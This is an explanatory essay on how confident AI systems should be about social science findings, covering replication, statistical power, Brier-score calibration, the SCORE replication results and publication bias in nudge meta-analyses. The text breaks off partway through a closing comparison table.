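# How confident AI systems should be about social science findings that may not replicate

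## What it means to be calibrated about a social science claim

Researchers in criminology, economics and education try to measure whether programmes run by governments, schools and police forces change people's behaviour as intended. Their findings reach the public through journals, newspapers and, increasingly, conversational AI systems. Some findings come from large trials that other teams have repeated, but many come from one study in one place. When an AI system reports a finding, it also conveys some degree of confidence in it, through a number or a phrase such as "research shows". That confidence can be too high or too low even when the system describes the study correctly.

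### Four claims behind one question

Suppose a user asks an AI system whether a mentoring programme for teenagers cuts crime. The only evidence is one trial, invented here for illustration. A city took 400 teenagers already known to the police and randomly chose half of them to get a mentor. Over the next year, the mentored teenagers averaged 0.36 arrests each and the others 0.60, so the mentored group had 40% fewer arrests. The difference was statistically significant, and a journal published the paper under the title "Mentoring reduces crime".

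A "yes" from the AI system could mean that researchers reported a reduction, that mentoring did lower arrests among those teenagers, that it lowered them by as much as 40%, or that it would lower arrests in the user's own city. A careful reader would give each of these claims a different probability.

It is close to certain, perhaps 98%, that the researchers reported a reduction, since anyone can check the paper. The remaining 2% covers misquotation and mismatches between the claim in an abstract and the claim the researchers tested. repliCATS's *Glossary*, written for a project that collected judgements about research claims, warns that such mismatches sometimes occur. The mentoring trial has this problem. Its estimand, the exact quantity the researchers tried to estimate, is the difference in arrests over one year between teenagers offered a mentor and teenagers left with the city's usual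 services. Arrests are only a rough measure of crime, and a one-year result doesn't show what happens over the next five years.

The claim that mentoring lowered arrests among these teenagers is less certain, say 75%. The lottery made the two groups alike on average, but chance can still put more of the calmer teenagers in one of them. The claim that arrests fell by at least 40% must be less probable again, because it can only be true if arrests fell at all. An unbiased estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low, so the probability would be near 50% at best. Journals' preference for striking results lowers it further, and 25% is reasonable.

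The user probably cares most about the remaining claim, that mentoring would work in another city. *Randomised trials in context*, a review of evidence-based medicine and policy, describes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument that a successful trial is good evidence that a treatment helped some of the people in it, but that a claim about a different population needs further evidence. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) drew on 635 papers covering 20 types of development intervention. It found that effects varied widely between studies and were smaller where governments ran the programme than where academics or charities did. According to *Generalisability*, an online chapter on trial design, one study in that collection predicted the direction of a similar study's effect only 61% of the time, and a naive prediction of its size was likely to miss by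 about 249%. A fair starting point would be 60% confidence that mentoring would work in the new city.

It is easy to replace a narrow claim with a broader one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models of that period with the original texts. Most of the models broadened the conclusions even when prompted to be accurate, and three of them did so in 26 to 73% of cases.

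### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Researchers check published results in several ways and have used the names for them loosely. The Center for Open Science, a US organisation that runs large checking projects, admits in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that it once gave the name "Reproducibility projects" to work that most people would call replication. It now defines each kind of check by what stays the same as in the original study. A reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data to answer the same question. A robustness check keeps the question and the data but uses other justifiable analyses. A replication keeps the question and uses independent data.

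To reproduce the mentoring trial, a second team would run the original code on the city's data file and check whether it gets 0.36 and 0.60 again. This catches typing errors and faulty code. To test analytical robustness, the team would keep the file but change the analysis by leaving out teenagers who moved away, adjusting for earlier arrests, or counting whether a teenager was arrested at all instead of how often. A result that vanishes under half of these choices deserves less confidence than one that survives them all. But if the lottery happened to put the calmer teenagers in the mentored group, that imbalance stays in the file however it is analyzed. Only a replication, with new teenagers and a new lottery, can test whether the result depended on it.

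Passing one check is therefore only weak evidence that a finding will pass the others. The Center for Open Science reports that the three checks were only modestly correlated in SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a large programme that applied all three to social and behavioural research and published its main results in 2026. When an AI system tells a user that a finding "has been reproduced", the user needs to know which check the finding passed.

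A replication can also be hard to interpret, because no second study copies the first in every respect. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), SCORE's replication paper, gives the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on a theory about what mattered in the original. If a second mentoring trial in another city finds no effect, the first result may have been a fluke, or mentoring may work in one city and fail in the other. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses a separate term, generalizability, for whether results apply in other contexts or populations, and adds that the best answer to "did it replicate?" may be a matter of degree.

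### The statistics behind the probabilities

Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often divide an effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individuals vary around the average. If yearly arrests in the mentoring trial have an SD of 1.2, the reduction of 0.24 arrests is an effect of 0.20 SD. Effects on exam marks or earnings can be expressed in the same unit.

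The mentoring trial's p-value is 0.046. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the assumption of no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is at or below 0.05. Greenland and colleagues stress that one of the assumptions is that nobody chose this analysis because its p-value was small. A 95% confidence interval comes from the same kind of calculation and shows which effect sizes fit the data reasonably well. For this trial, it runs from almost zero to 0.40 SD, or from a 1% to a 79% drop in arrests.

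A p-value of 0.046 does not make the effect 95% likely to be real, though many trained people think it does. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such results, and reports the error in every group. In one of those studies, from 1986, Michael Oakes showed 70 academic psychologists six false statements about a result with a p-value of 0.01, including that a repeat of the experiment would give a significant result 99% of the time. Between 60 and 86% of the psychologists accepted each of three of the statements as true.

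The chance that a replication succeeds depends on statistical power, the probability that a study yields a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. If mentoring's true effect is 0.20 SD, a trial with 400 teenagers has a power of about 52%, so an identical replication would fail to detect the effect almost half the time.

Power also helps in estimating how likely the original effect is to be real. Suppose 100 programmes are each tested in a trial like this one, and 10 of them work, with effects of 0.20 SD. About five of the 10 will show a significant benefit. Of the 90 that do nothing, about two will show one by luck, since the 5% threshold lets through 2.5% in each direction. Roughly 69% of the significant benefits are then real. If 30 of the 100 programmes work, the figure rises to 90%. The p-value is the same in both cases. The difference comes entirely from how often programmes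 of this kind work, which the trial itself cannot measure. If the researchers also tried several analyses and kept the best, both percentages fall.

Publication bias means that significant or striking results are more likely to be published. It distorts the size of published effects as well as their number. Suppose mentoring has a true effect of 0.10 SD. A trial with 400 teenagers will detect it only about 17% of the time, when chance pushes the estimate up to nearly 0.20 SD or more. The significant benefits will average about 0.25 SD, two and a half times the true effect. A reader who sees only those trials will find that they all show a benefit, and will greatly overestimate its size. Publication bias seems to be strong in practice. In a subsample of 200 papers, the SCORE researchers estimated that 89.6% of 3,066 claims were significant. If journals published every result, the share would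 be that high only when nearly all the hypotheses were true and the studies were large enough to confirm them.

Heterogeneity is real variation in an effect between places, groups or versions of a programme, beyond sampling error. Suppose that mentoring reduces arrests by an average of 0.10 SD across cities, and that the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. Arrests would then rise in about one city in six. With enough trials, researchers could narrow the confidence interval for the average to between 0.08 and 0.12, but a mayor who expected her own city's effect to fall in that range would probably be wrong. The prediction interval, which gives the likely range for one new city, is about −0.10 to 0.30 SD.

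### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A forecaster, human or machine, is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true, so about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability are true. Calibration can only be judged across many answers, because any single claim turns out either true or false. It is different from resolution, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate the claims that turn out true from those that do not.

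The Brier score measures both at once. For *N* claims with stated probabilities *p* and outcomes *y*, coded 1 for true and 0 for false, it is the mean squared gap:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n - y_n)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, notes that the Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect a worse score if they state anything other than their best estimate. If a claim has probability π of being true and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − π)² + π(1 − π). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals π. For a claim that is 70% likely, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, saying 50% gives 0.25 and saying 100% gives 0.30.

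The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. Group the claims by stated probability, so that group *k* holds *n*ₖ claims, all given probability *p*ₖ, of which a share *ȳ*ₖ turn out true, and let *ȳ* be the share of all claims that turn out true. Then, with the labels that *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) uses:

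$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

The uncertainty term in the Brier score depends only on the share of claims that are true, and it peaks at 0.25 when half of them are. Resolution lowers the score, and calibration error raises it.

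Five forecasters judge the same ten policy claims, of which five turn out to be true. One gives every claim a 50% chance of being true, and another gives every claim 95%. The other three read the studies and sort the claims the same way, into five promising ones, of which four prove true, and five doubtful ones, of which one does. These three differ only in the probabilities they assign.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
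|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% to every claim | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 95% to every claim | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.4525 |
| Sorts, then says 80% or 20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Sorts, then says 100% or 0% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Sorts, then says 60% or 40% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

If five of ten programmes work, a forecaster who says 50% for each is perfectly calibrated, but a city council with money for only five would not learn which to fund. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) makes the general point that a forecast that never varies has no resolution, however well calibrated it is. About half of the published social science claims that SCORE tested replicated, so a system could get close to calibration on such claims by answering "50%" every time.

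The last two rows show that overconfidence and timidity worsen the score by the same amount. Both forecasters gained from sorting, then lost part of that gain by moving 20 points away from the right number. Overconfidence can also outweigh the whole gain. Siegert gives an artificial example with six equally common kinds of event, whose true probabilities run from 5% to 55%. The forecaster gives the exact probability for five of them but calls the 55% kind certain. That one mistake produces a calibration error of 0.034 against a resolution of 0.029, so the forecast scores worse than a constant 30%, the average rate.

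### Why policy claims are a hard test for AI systems

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. Siegert's real-data example uses ten years of daily temperature forecasts for Dresden, with more than 3,600 outcomes. Policy claims, by contrast, are rarely settled. SCORE drew on 3,900 papers and completed replications for 164 of them, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging success. Having so few settled claims limits what anyone can learn about a model's calibration. Even with 100 settled claims that a model put at 70%, the observed share of true ones would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. A test also has to fix in advance a claim with an outcome to check, such as "a new trial in another city will find at least 0.10 SD fewer arrests" rather than "mentoring works."

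Another difficulty is that language models learn about mentoring largely from papers and articles about papers, and publication bias has already removed many of the disappointing trials. Ten favourable studies in the training text might be the only ten that were run, or ten out of thirty. Much of the commentary also comes from people who make the errors that Lytsy and colleagues catalogue, so a model that imitates how experts write about significant results would probably be overconfident too. Later training can add to the problem when it rewards correct answers but does not penalize confident guesses, which is why *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier score to the reward.

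These errors matter more when many people ask the same model, because they all get the same error. If a thousand officials each asked a different adviser, some advisers would be too sure and others too cautious, so part of the error would cancel out. There is also evidence that people absorb the confidence an AI system displays. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, practised with an AI classifier that was 94% accurate, and then worked without it. Among those who had seen the classifier's original, cautious probabilities, judgements became less extreme and calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Those who had seen probabilities corrected to match the classifier's true accuracy, which were close to 0 or 100%, did not improve.

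The result complicates the case for calibrated AI, because people learned best from a display that understated how good the classifier was. But it is a weak reason to make a policy adviser deliberately vague. The novices were learning a skill to use later on their own, while someone deciding whether to fund a programme needs the probability that best fits the evidence available now.

An AI system that ends every answer with "the evidence is mixed and more research is needed" is like a forecaster who always says 50%. It will seldom be clearly wrong, but it gives the same answer about a programme with a single small trial behind it as about one that has succeeded in twenty cities, and a council that listens to it may drop both. Overconfidence does more visible harm, because it can lead a council to spend money on a programme that does nothing. For the mentoring scheme, a useful answer would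 give about a 75% chance that it lowered arrests in the original city, about a 25% chance that it lowered them by the advertised 40%, and about a 60% chance that it would lower them at all in the user's city.

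## How often published claims held up in the SCORE replications

In the example of 100 imaginary programmes, each with one trial, the chance that a significant benefit was real depended on how many of the programmes worked, which no single trial can show. SCORE's replications are a broad attempt to measure something close to that for published social science. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science and 291 co-authors report testing 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half held up, but this does not mean that any given published claim has a 50% chance of being true.

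### How the teams chose and tested the claims

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded SCORE to test whether people and machines can predict which claims will replicate, so the programme needed claims whose replication results were known. The researchers chose 62 well-known journals and drew a random sample of 3,900 papers, balanced across journals and years. From each paper they took a claim that rested on a positive statistical result about people or human organisations. They made 1,500 of the papers eligible for replication.

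From that point on, feasibility decided which papers were tested. Research teams signed up for papers that suited their skills, budgets and access to data. They started on 198 papers and finished 164. The organisers later reviewed 380 papers that had found no team, and judged that a fifth would be hard to repeat with new participants because they dealt with sensitive populations such as prisoners. Some had followed people for longer than the project could last. The sample therefore probably leans towards quicker and cheaper studies, and away from research that policymakers often ask about. Tyner and colleagues say there are equally plausible arguments that costly studies replicate better and that they replicate worse.

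Each team wrote a plan. Before the work began, independent reviewers criticised the plan, as did one of the original authors if any agreed to take part. The team then registered the plan publicly. The teams collected new data for 98 papers. For the other 66, they found existing data that the original study had not used. Where the researchers could put results on a common scale, the median sample was 545, compared with 206 in the original studies. The median power to detect an effect as large as the published one was 99.6%.

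### What counted as success

The most common test of success is a significant result in the same direction as the original. By that test, 49.3% of papers replicated, with a 95% confidence interval of 43.8 to 54.7%. Another 40.4% produced no significant result, and 9.7% produced a significant result in the opposite direction. These figures weight every paper equally, so if three claims from one paper were tested, each counts as a third. When every claim is weighted equally, the success rate is 55.1%.

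The effects were also usually smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues converted most results to Pearson's *r*, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The median was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. In a trial with two equal groups, these correspond to differences of about 0.52 and 0.20 standard deviations between the groups. The replication found a smaller effect in 80% of papers, but that share would have been close to half if the original estimates had been unbiased.

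Significance is only one way to judge a replication. Suppose one mentoring trial finds that arrests fell by 0.20 SD, and a second trial, with 1,600 teenagers, finds a drop of 0.08 SD. The second result is not significant (p = 0.11), so by that test the replication fails. But pooling the two trials gives a significant reduction of about 0.10 SD (p = 0.02), which counts as a success. The replication also succeeds if the new estimate only has to lie inside the first trial's confidence interval (almost zero to 0.40 SD), but it fails if the first estimate has to lie inside the second trial's interval (−0.02 to 0.18 SD).

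Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria for judging whether a replication succeeded, not all of which suited every paper. The success rate ranged from 28.6%, when the original effect had to lie inside the replication's confidence interval, to 74.8%, when the researchers pooled the old and new results. Pooling favours success here because the programme had selected only positive original results. The typical correlation between two criteria was 0.51, so a paper that passed one often failed another.

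How well calibrated an AI system appears depends on the criterion for replication. A model that gave each of these papers a 50% chance of replicating would look well calibrated if success meant statistical significance, badly overconfident under the strictest criterion, and too cautious under the most lenient one.

### Why the results cannot rank the fields

For someone asking about a policing study, the replication rate for criminology is more useful than the rate for social science as a whole. Tyner and colleagues give rates for six fields. The intervals in the table below are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of papers in each field.

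| Field | Papers | Replicated | Approximate interval | Median *r*, original | Median *r*, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 25–62% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 32–63% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 37–62% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology, including criminology | 18 | 51.1% | 30–72% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 29–74% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
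| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 37–83% | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Chance alone could easily have produced the whole ranking of the six fields, since a test for any difference among them gave a p-value of 0.76. Education's success rate was 21 percentage points higher than that of economics, with a margin of error of about 33 points either way. Researchers would need about 90 papers from each field to detect a true gap of this size with 80% power. The order also changes with the weighting. Sociology is ahead of economics when papers have equal weight, but slightly behind when claims do, with 15 successes in 33 claims against 18 in 38.

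Replication methods also differed by field. For 12 of the 13 education papers, the teams used existing data, often from thousands of pupils, while they collected new data for about four-fifths of the psychology replications. A successful replication with existing data shows that a pattern in one dataset also appears in another. It gives little evidence about whether a reading programme that worked in one trial would work in a second.

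Criminology contributed only five claims, all from one journal. Three replicated (60%), but the interval around that rate runs from about 23% to 88%. An AI system that quoted 60% as the replication rate for criminology would be giving a precise answer based on very little evidence. The rate for all 164 papers is a better starting point for any of these fields. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), which summarises the whole programme, reports that no field was consistently ahead across reproduction, robustness and replication.

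### How many of the claims are true

A replication can succeed because the claim is true and the new study detects the effect, or because the claim is false and the new study gets a lucky result. If *s* is the share of claims that are true, and luck produces a significant result in the claimed direction 2.5% of the time, then:

$$\text{success rate} = s \times \text{power} + (1-s) \times 0.025$$

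Solving for *s* gives:

$$s = \frac{\text{success rate} - 0.025}{\text{power} - 0.025}$$

With a success rate of 49.3% and power of 0.9, the share of true claims is 0.468 / 0.875, or about 53%. With power of 0.6, it is 0.468 / 0.575, or about 81%. At power of 0.5, nearly all the claims would have to be true to produce the same success rate. So the replication rate alone cannot show how many claims are true.

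At the reported median power of 99.6%, the share would be about 48%, but that power applies only if the true effect is as large as the published one. Because publication bias inflates published effects, the real power is usually lower. According to Tyner and colleagues, the median replication with new data had 94.5% power to detect an effect three-quarters of the original size. That replication would have about 66% power if the true effect were half the original size.

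At 66% power, the formula implies that about 74 of every 100 claims are true. The replications would detect about 49 of those and miss the other 25 because the effects, though real, were smaller than first reported. Of the 26 false claims, at most one would pass by chance. In this example, half of the claims replicate but only about a quarter are false, and a claim that fails its replication still has a roughly even chance of being true.

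The median effect in the replications was 0.10, less than half the original median of 0.25. But the replication median covers both true claims and false ones, whose effects are near zero, so the effects for true claims probably shrank by less than the medians did.

The teams found significant effects in the opposite direction for 16 of the 164 papers, which does not fit the formula. If false claims had no effect at all, luck would produce such a result 2.5% of the time, or for about two papers even if half the claims were false. Some effects may really reverse between settings, and some replications may have had misleading data or analysis. Whatever caused these results might also produce false successes. If replications of false claims were significant in the claimed direction as often as in the opposite one, 9.7 percentage points of the 49.3% would be false successes, leaving 39.6 points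 for true claims. The share of true claims would then be about 44% with power of 0.9 and about 60% with power of 0.66.

The plausible range is therefore about 45% to 80%. An AI system that knows only that a positive claim appeared in a journal like these could reasonably give it a 50% chance of reaching significance in a large replication, and about a 60% chance that the effect exists in the claimed direction. It should also expect the effect to be about half the published size or less. It should then adjust all of these numbers based on the details of the particular study.

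### When researchers rerun the original analysis

Some replications may fail because the original paper misreported its own results. To see how common that is, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tried to rerun published analyses on the original data. They looked online for the data behind 600 of the SCORE papers or asked the authors for it. Authors provided data for only 24% of the papers.

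Reproduction rates depended heavily on what the authors had shared. According to the Center for Open Science, when the team had both data and code, 77% of papers reproduced precisely and 91% at least approximately. A result counted as approximately reproduced if effects came within 15% of the published figures and p-values within 0.05. When the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census, the rates fell to 11% and 38%. For the roughly 22 papers with data but no code, Miske and colleagues give rates of 43% and 73% in the accepted manuscript.

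About 74% of the papers that the team could test reproduced at least approximately. If papers without usable data count as failures, the figure is 17.5%. Miske and colleagues explain that the higher figure is closer to how often papers report their results accurately, while the lower one is how often an outsider managed to confirm those results. The gap matters most in education, where only 3% of papers had data from the authors, compared with 39% in economics and 54% in political science. Missing data means that nobody outside the original team has been able to check the numbers, but an AI system should not treat it as evidence that a result is wrong.

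Sharing data and code is now more common, and results seem to reproduce more often when journals require it. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) examined 110 papers from 2022 and 2023, all from journals with this requirement. About 85% of the results reproduced. The teams checking them still found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Many were harmless, but some were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a mislabeled treatment variable.

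The teams also tried other reasonable analyses of the same data, and 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. Estimates were least robust to changes in the outcome measure, such as sorting a continuous variable into categories, with only 45% staying significant in the same direction. More experienced teams found less robustness, so the overall figure might have been lower if expert teams had checked every paper. Brodeur and colleagues regard their sample as highly selective and their reproducibility rate as possibly an optimistic upper bound. SCORE's own reanalysis study also found that conclusions can change with the analyst.

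Even so, the median effect in these reanalyses was 99% of the published one, whereas the median correlation in SCORE's replications fell by 58%. The comparison is rough, because the two projects covered different papers and Brodeur and colleagues looked mostly at observational studies, but it suggests that faulty code and fragile analyses explain only part of the drop in the replications. Reanalysis can't remove luck in the original data, such as an uneven lottery in the mentoring trial. Shared data and working code should therefore make an AI system much more confident that a paper reports its numbers correctly, but only slightly more confident that a new study would find the same thing.

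### Objections to the replications

Defenders of an original study often reply that the replication changed something important. In one SCORE example, two teams used different procedures to test a claim that Bhattacharjee and colleagues published in 2017 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The original correlation was 0.25. One team found a correlation of 0.41 and the other found −0.25. If only one team had run its study, the claim would have looked either very strong or completely wrong.

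Tyner and colleagues accept that a replication can turn out to test a different claim from the original. But that does little to help someone who wants to use the finding, such as a city council. If an effect appears only under conditions that nobody has identified, the original researchers may have been right about their own participants, but the council still has no reason to expect the same result.

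A replication can also be faulty or unlucky. Four teams followed the same procedure to test a claim that Yang and colleagues had published in 2013 in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. The original correlation was 0.33. Three teams found correlations of 0.15, 0.21 and 0.23, but the fourth found −0.12. The combined correlation was 0.12, which supports the claim but is only about a third of the original. Tyner and colleagues say that the large samples, the use of original materials and the outside review of every plan justify some confidence in the replications, but that one failed replication is not enough to show that a claim is wrong.

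A successful replication can also mislead, because it may repeat the original study's mistake. Suppose a survey finds fewer arrests among teenagers with mentors, but only because more organised families sign their children up. A second survey in another city would probably find the same pattern, even if mentoring did nothing. This is a serious limit for policy questions, because the 60% estimate above is only the chance that a claimed pattern exists. When the original study was observational, the chance that a programme caused the pattern must be lower. A randomised trial avoids this problem because a lottery decides who gets a mentor.

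The sample is also limited to papers from 2009 to 2018, and many journals have tightened their rules since then. Among the 62 journals that Miske and colleagues followed, the share that required authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% by mid-2025. The Center for Open Science says that newer research might therefore hold up better. That would justify a somewhat higher starting probability for a recent paper with open data, but the size of the increase can't be estimated from these replications.

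Tyner and colleagues write that "the problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence." They do not consider a replication rate of about half scandalous. They argue that nobody knows what the best rate would be, because researchers who test unlikely ideas will produce many false leads and a few important discoveries. They think a high rate may matter more for findings that guide policy.

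## How publication bias inflated the measured effect of nudges

In SCORE's replications, the median effect was less than half the published one. Publication bias probably explains much of that drop, but replications also use new participants and settings, so they can't isolate the cause. Research on nudges comes closer to isolating it, because two teams working with US governments kept a record of every trial they ran, including the failures.

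A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented to people. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in a 2008 book. In their definition, a nudge changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's financial incentives. Examples include a letter that tells households how much electricity their neighbours use and a text message about an appointment. Another common type is the default, such as a pension plan that enrols employees unless they opt out. Nudges are cheap, and by 2017 governments had set up more than 200 teams to design them.

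### Three estimates of the average nudge

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 200 studies in their meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of nudging*. After they corrected their data, the average effect was 0.43 SD, with a confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.48. They concluded that nudges work across many kinds of behaviour, populations and places. They also found signs of publication bias, and calculated that the average would fall to 0.31 if the bias was moderate and to 0.08 if it was severe. But they thought the data only partly supported the severe case, and kept the average unadjusted for publication bias as their main result.

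*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) used the same data and put the average effect at 0.04, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds 95% of the probability under its model) of 0 to 0.14. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

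These teams could only infer what was missing from the published record, but DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of all trials by two organisations. One was the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which works with US federal agencies, and the other was the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mainly with cities. They kept 126 randomised trials with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated, and compared them with 26 similar trials from academic journals. They excluded trials that changed a default option.

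In the journals, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points, from a base of 26%. In the government trials, it raised take-up by 1.4 points, from a base of 17%. The government trials were also larger, with a median of 10,006 people receiving each nudge, compared with 484 in the journals.

However, the two sets of nudges differed. More than a quarter of the academic ones involved personal contact, while the government teams relied mostly on emails, letters and postcards. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, and that differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. Selective publication here includes researchers never writing up disappointing trials, as well as journals rejecting them.

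### Why selection inflates an average

In the earlier mentoring example, a true effect of 0.10 SD turned into an average of about 0.25 SD among the significant benefits. That figure follows from the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, which is about 0.10 SD in a trial with 400 participants. If journals publish only benefits with *z* (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 1.96, a trial needs an estimate above 0.196 to appear in print. For a true effect θ and standard error σ, the average published estimate is:

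$$E[x \mid x > 1.96\sigma] = \theta + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}, \qquad c = 1.96 - \frac{\theta}{\sigma}$$

Here φ(*c*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *c*, and 1 − Φ(*c*) is the area under the curve to the right of *c*, which is the share of trials that journals publish. With these numbers, *c* is 0.96, the height is 0.252 and the area is 0.169. Their ratio is 1.49, so the average published estimate is 0.10 + 0.10 × 1.49, or about 0.25.

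More studies of this kind make the problem harder to see. A standard meta-analysis of ten published trials would typically report an effect of 0.25, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.31. With 100 published trials, which would require about 600 trials in all, the interval would run from 0.23 to 0.27. The true effect of 0.10 is far outside both intervals. The narrower interval correctly reflects the smaller random error in an average of more estimates, but it doesn't reflect the bias from leaving out the 500 or so unpublished trials.

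Larger trials reduce the inflation because they can detect the true effect even when chance doesn't exaggerate it. The table applies the same formula to trials of four sizes, all with a true effect of 0.10 SD.

| Participants | Standard error | Share published | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 7% | 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 52% | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | nearly all | 0.10 |

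DellaVigna and Linos ran a similar calculation with their estimated effects for the government nudges. If the trials had gone through the same selection as academic ones, the average effect of 1.4 points would have appeared to be 2.4. If the trials had also been as small as academic ones, it would have appeared to be 3.4. With small samples but no selection, the average stayed at 1.4.

### How statisticians correct for missing studies

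**Funnel asymmetry regressions** use the pattern in the table above. A plot of effects against standard errors should look like a symmetrical funnel, with small trials scattered widely around the same average as large ones. If small trials show larger effects on average, some unfavourable ones may be missing. David Card and Alan Krueger used this idea in 1995 to look for bias in minimum wage research. The regression fits a line through the published results and extends it to a standard error of zero, where an infinitely large trial would be:

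$$x_i = b_0 + b_1\,\sigma_i + \text{error}$$

The intercept *b*₀ is the corrected effect, and the slope *b*₁ measures the asymmetry. Fitting this line to the four averages in the table, with more weight on the precise ones, gives a corrected effect of 0.06. This is too low because the true relationship is curved, as selection barely affects the largest trials. Replacing the standard error with its square gives 0.099, which is almost exactly right. But when the true effect is zero, the straight line tends to do better, so analysts must choose between the two or combine them.

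The slope in this example is 1.9. In the nudge data it was 2.1, which Maier and colleagues call severe. However, the method assumes that true effects are unrelated to sample size. If researchers use small samples when they expect large effects, or if powerful nudges are expensive to deliver to many people, a real difference will look like bias in the regression. In-person nudges, for instance, had larger effects and smaller samples.

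**Selection models** describe the filter directly. The version that DellaVigna and Linos adapted comes from the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy, who published it in 2019. The analyst assumes a shape for the distribution of true effects, usually a normal curve, and then adds sampling error to get *g*(*x*), the distribution of estimates from all trials. The next ingredient is *w*(*x*), the relative chance of publication, which is 1 for a significant result and γ for any other. The published estimates should then follow:

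$$f(x \mid \text{published}) = \frac{w(x)\,g(x)}{\int w(u)\,g(u)\,du}$$

The method finds the average effect, the spread of effects and the value of γ that make the observed results most likely. The estimate of γ depends largely on the results near the significance threshold. DellaVigna and Linos took the nudge with the strongest result from each academic trial. Nine trials had a test statistic just above the threshold (1.96 to 2.96), and only two had one just below it (0.96 to 1.96). Their full model put γ at 0.10, meaning that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to appear as one with a significant result. The corrected academic average was 3.9 points, with a standard error of 1.9.

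That result depended on the assumed shape of the distribution of effects. Most effects were small and a few were very large, so a single normal curve fitted badly and DellaVigna and Linos used a mixture of two. About 86% of the academic trials came from a group with an average effect of 1.3 points, and the rest from a group averaging about 19, so the overall figure of 3.9 describes neither group well. A regression on the same trials put academic effects close to zero after adjusting for precision, though the uncertainty was large enough to cover both results.

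**Bayesian model averaging** combines estimates from many models instead of relying on one. Maier and colleagues fitted models to the nudge data that differed in whether they assumed an average effect of zero, whether they allowed effects to vary, and whether they included publication bias, through either a selection model or a regression. Each model gets a weight proportional to its initial plausibility times how well it predicted the data. Suppose a model without bias estimates the effect at 0.43 and gets 1% of the weight, a model with bias and a small effect of 0.10 gets 40%, and a model with bias and no effect gets 59%. The weighted average is 0.04. Averaging reduces the influence of any one bad model, but the result can still be wrong if all the models share a false assumption.

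The table compares the corrections that the three teams applied to the same nudge data.

| Correction | Team | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mertens and colleagues | 0.43 |
| Selection model, assuming moderate bias | Mertens and colleagues | 0.31 |
| Selection model, assuming severe bias | Mertens and colleagues | 0.08 |
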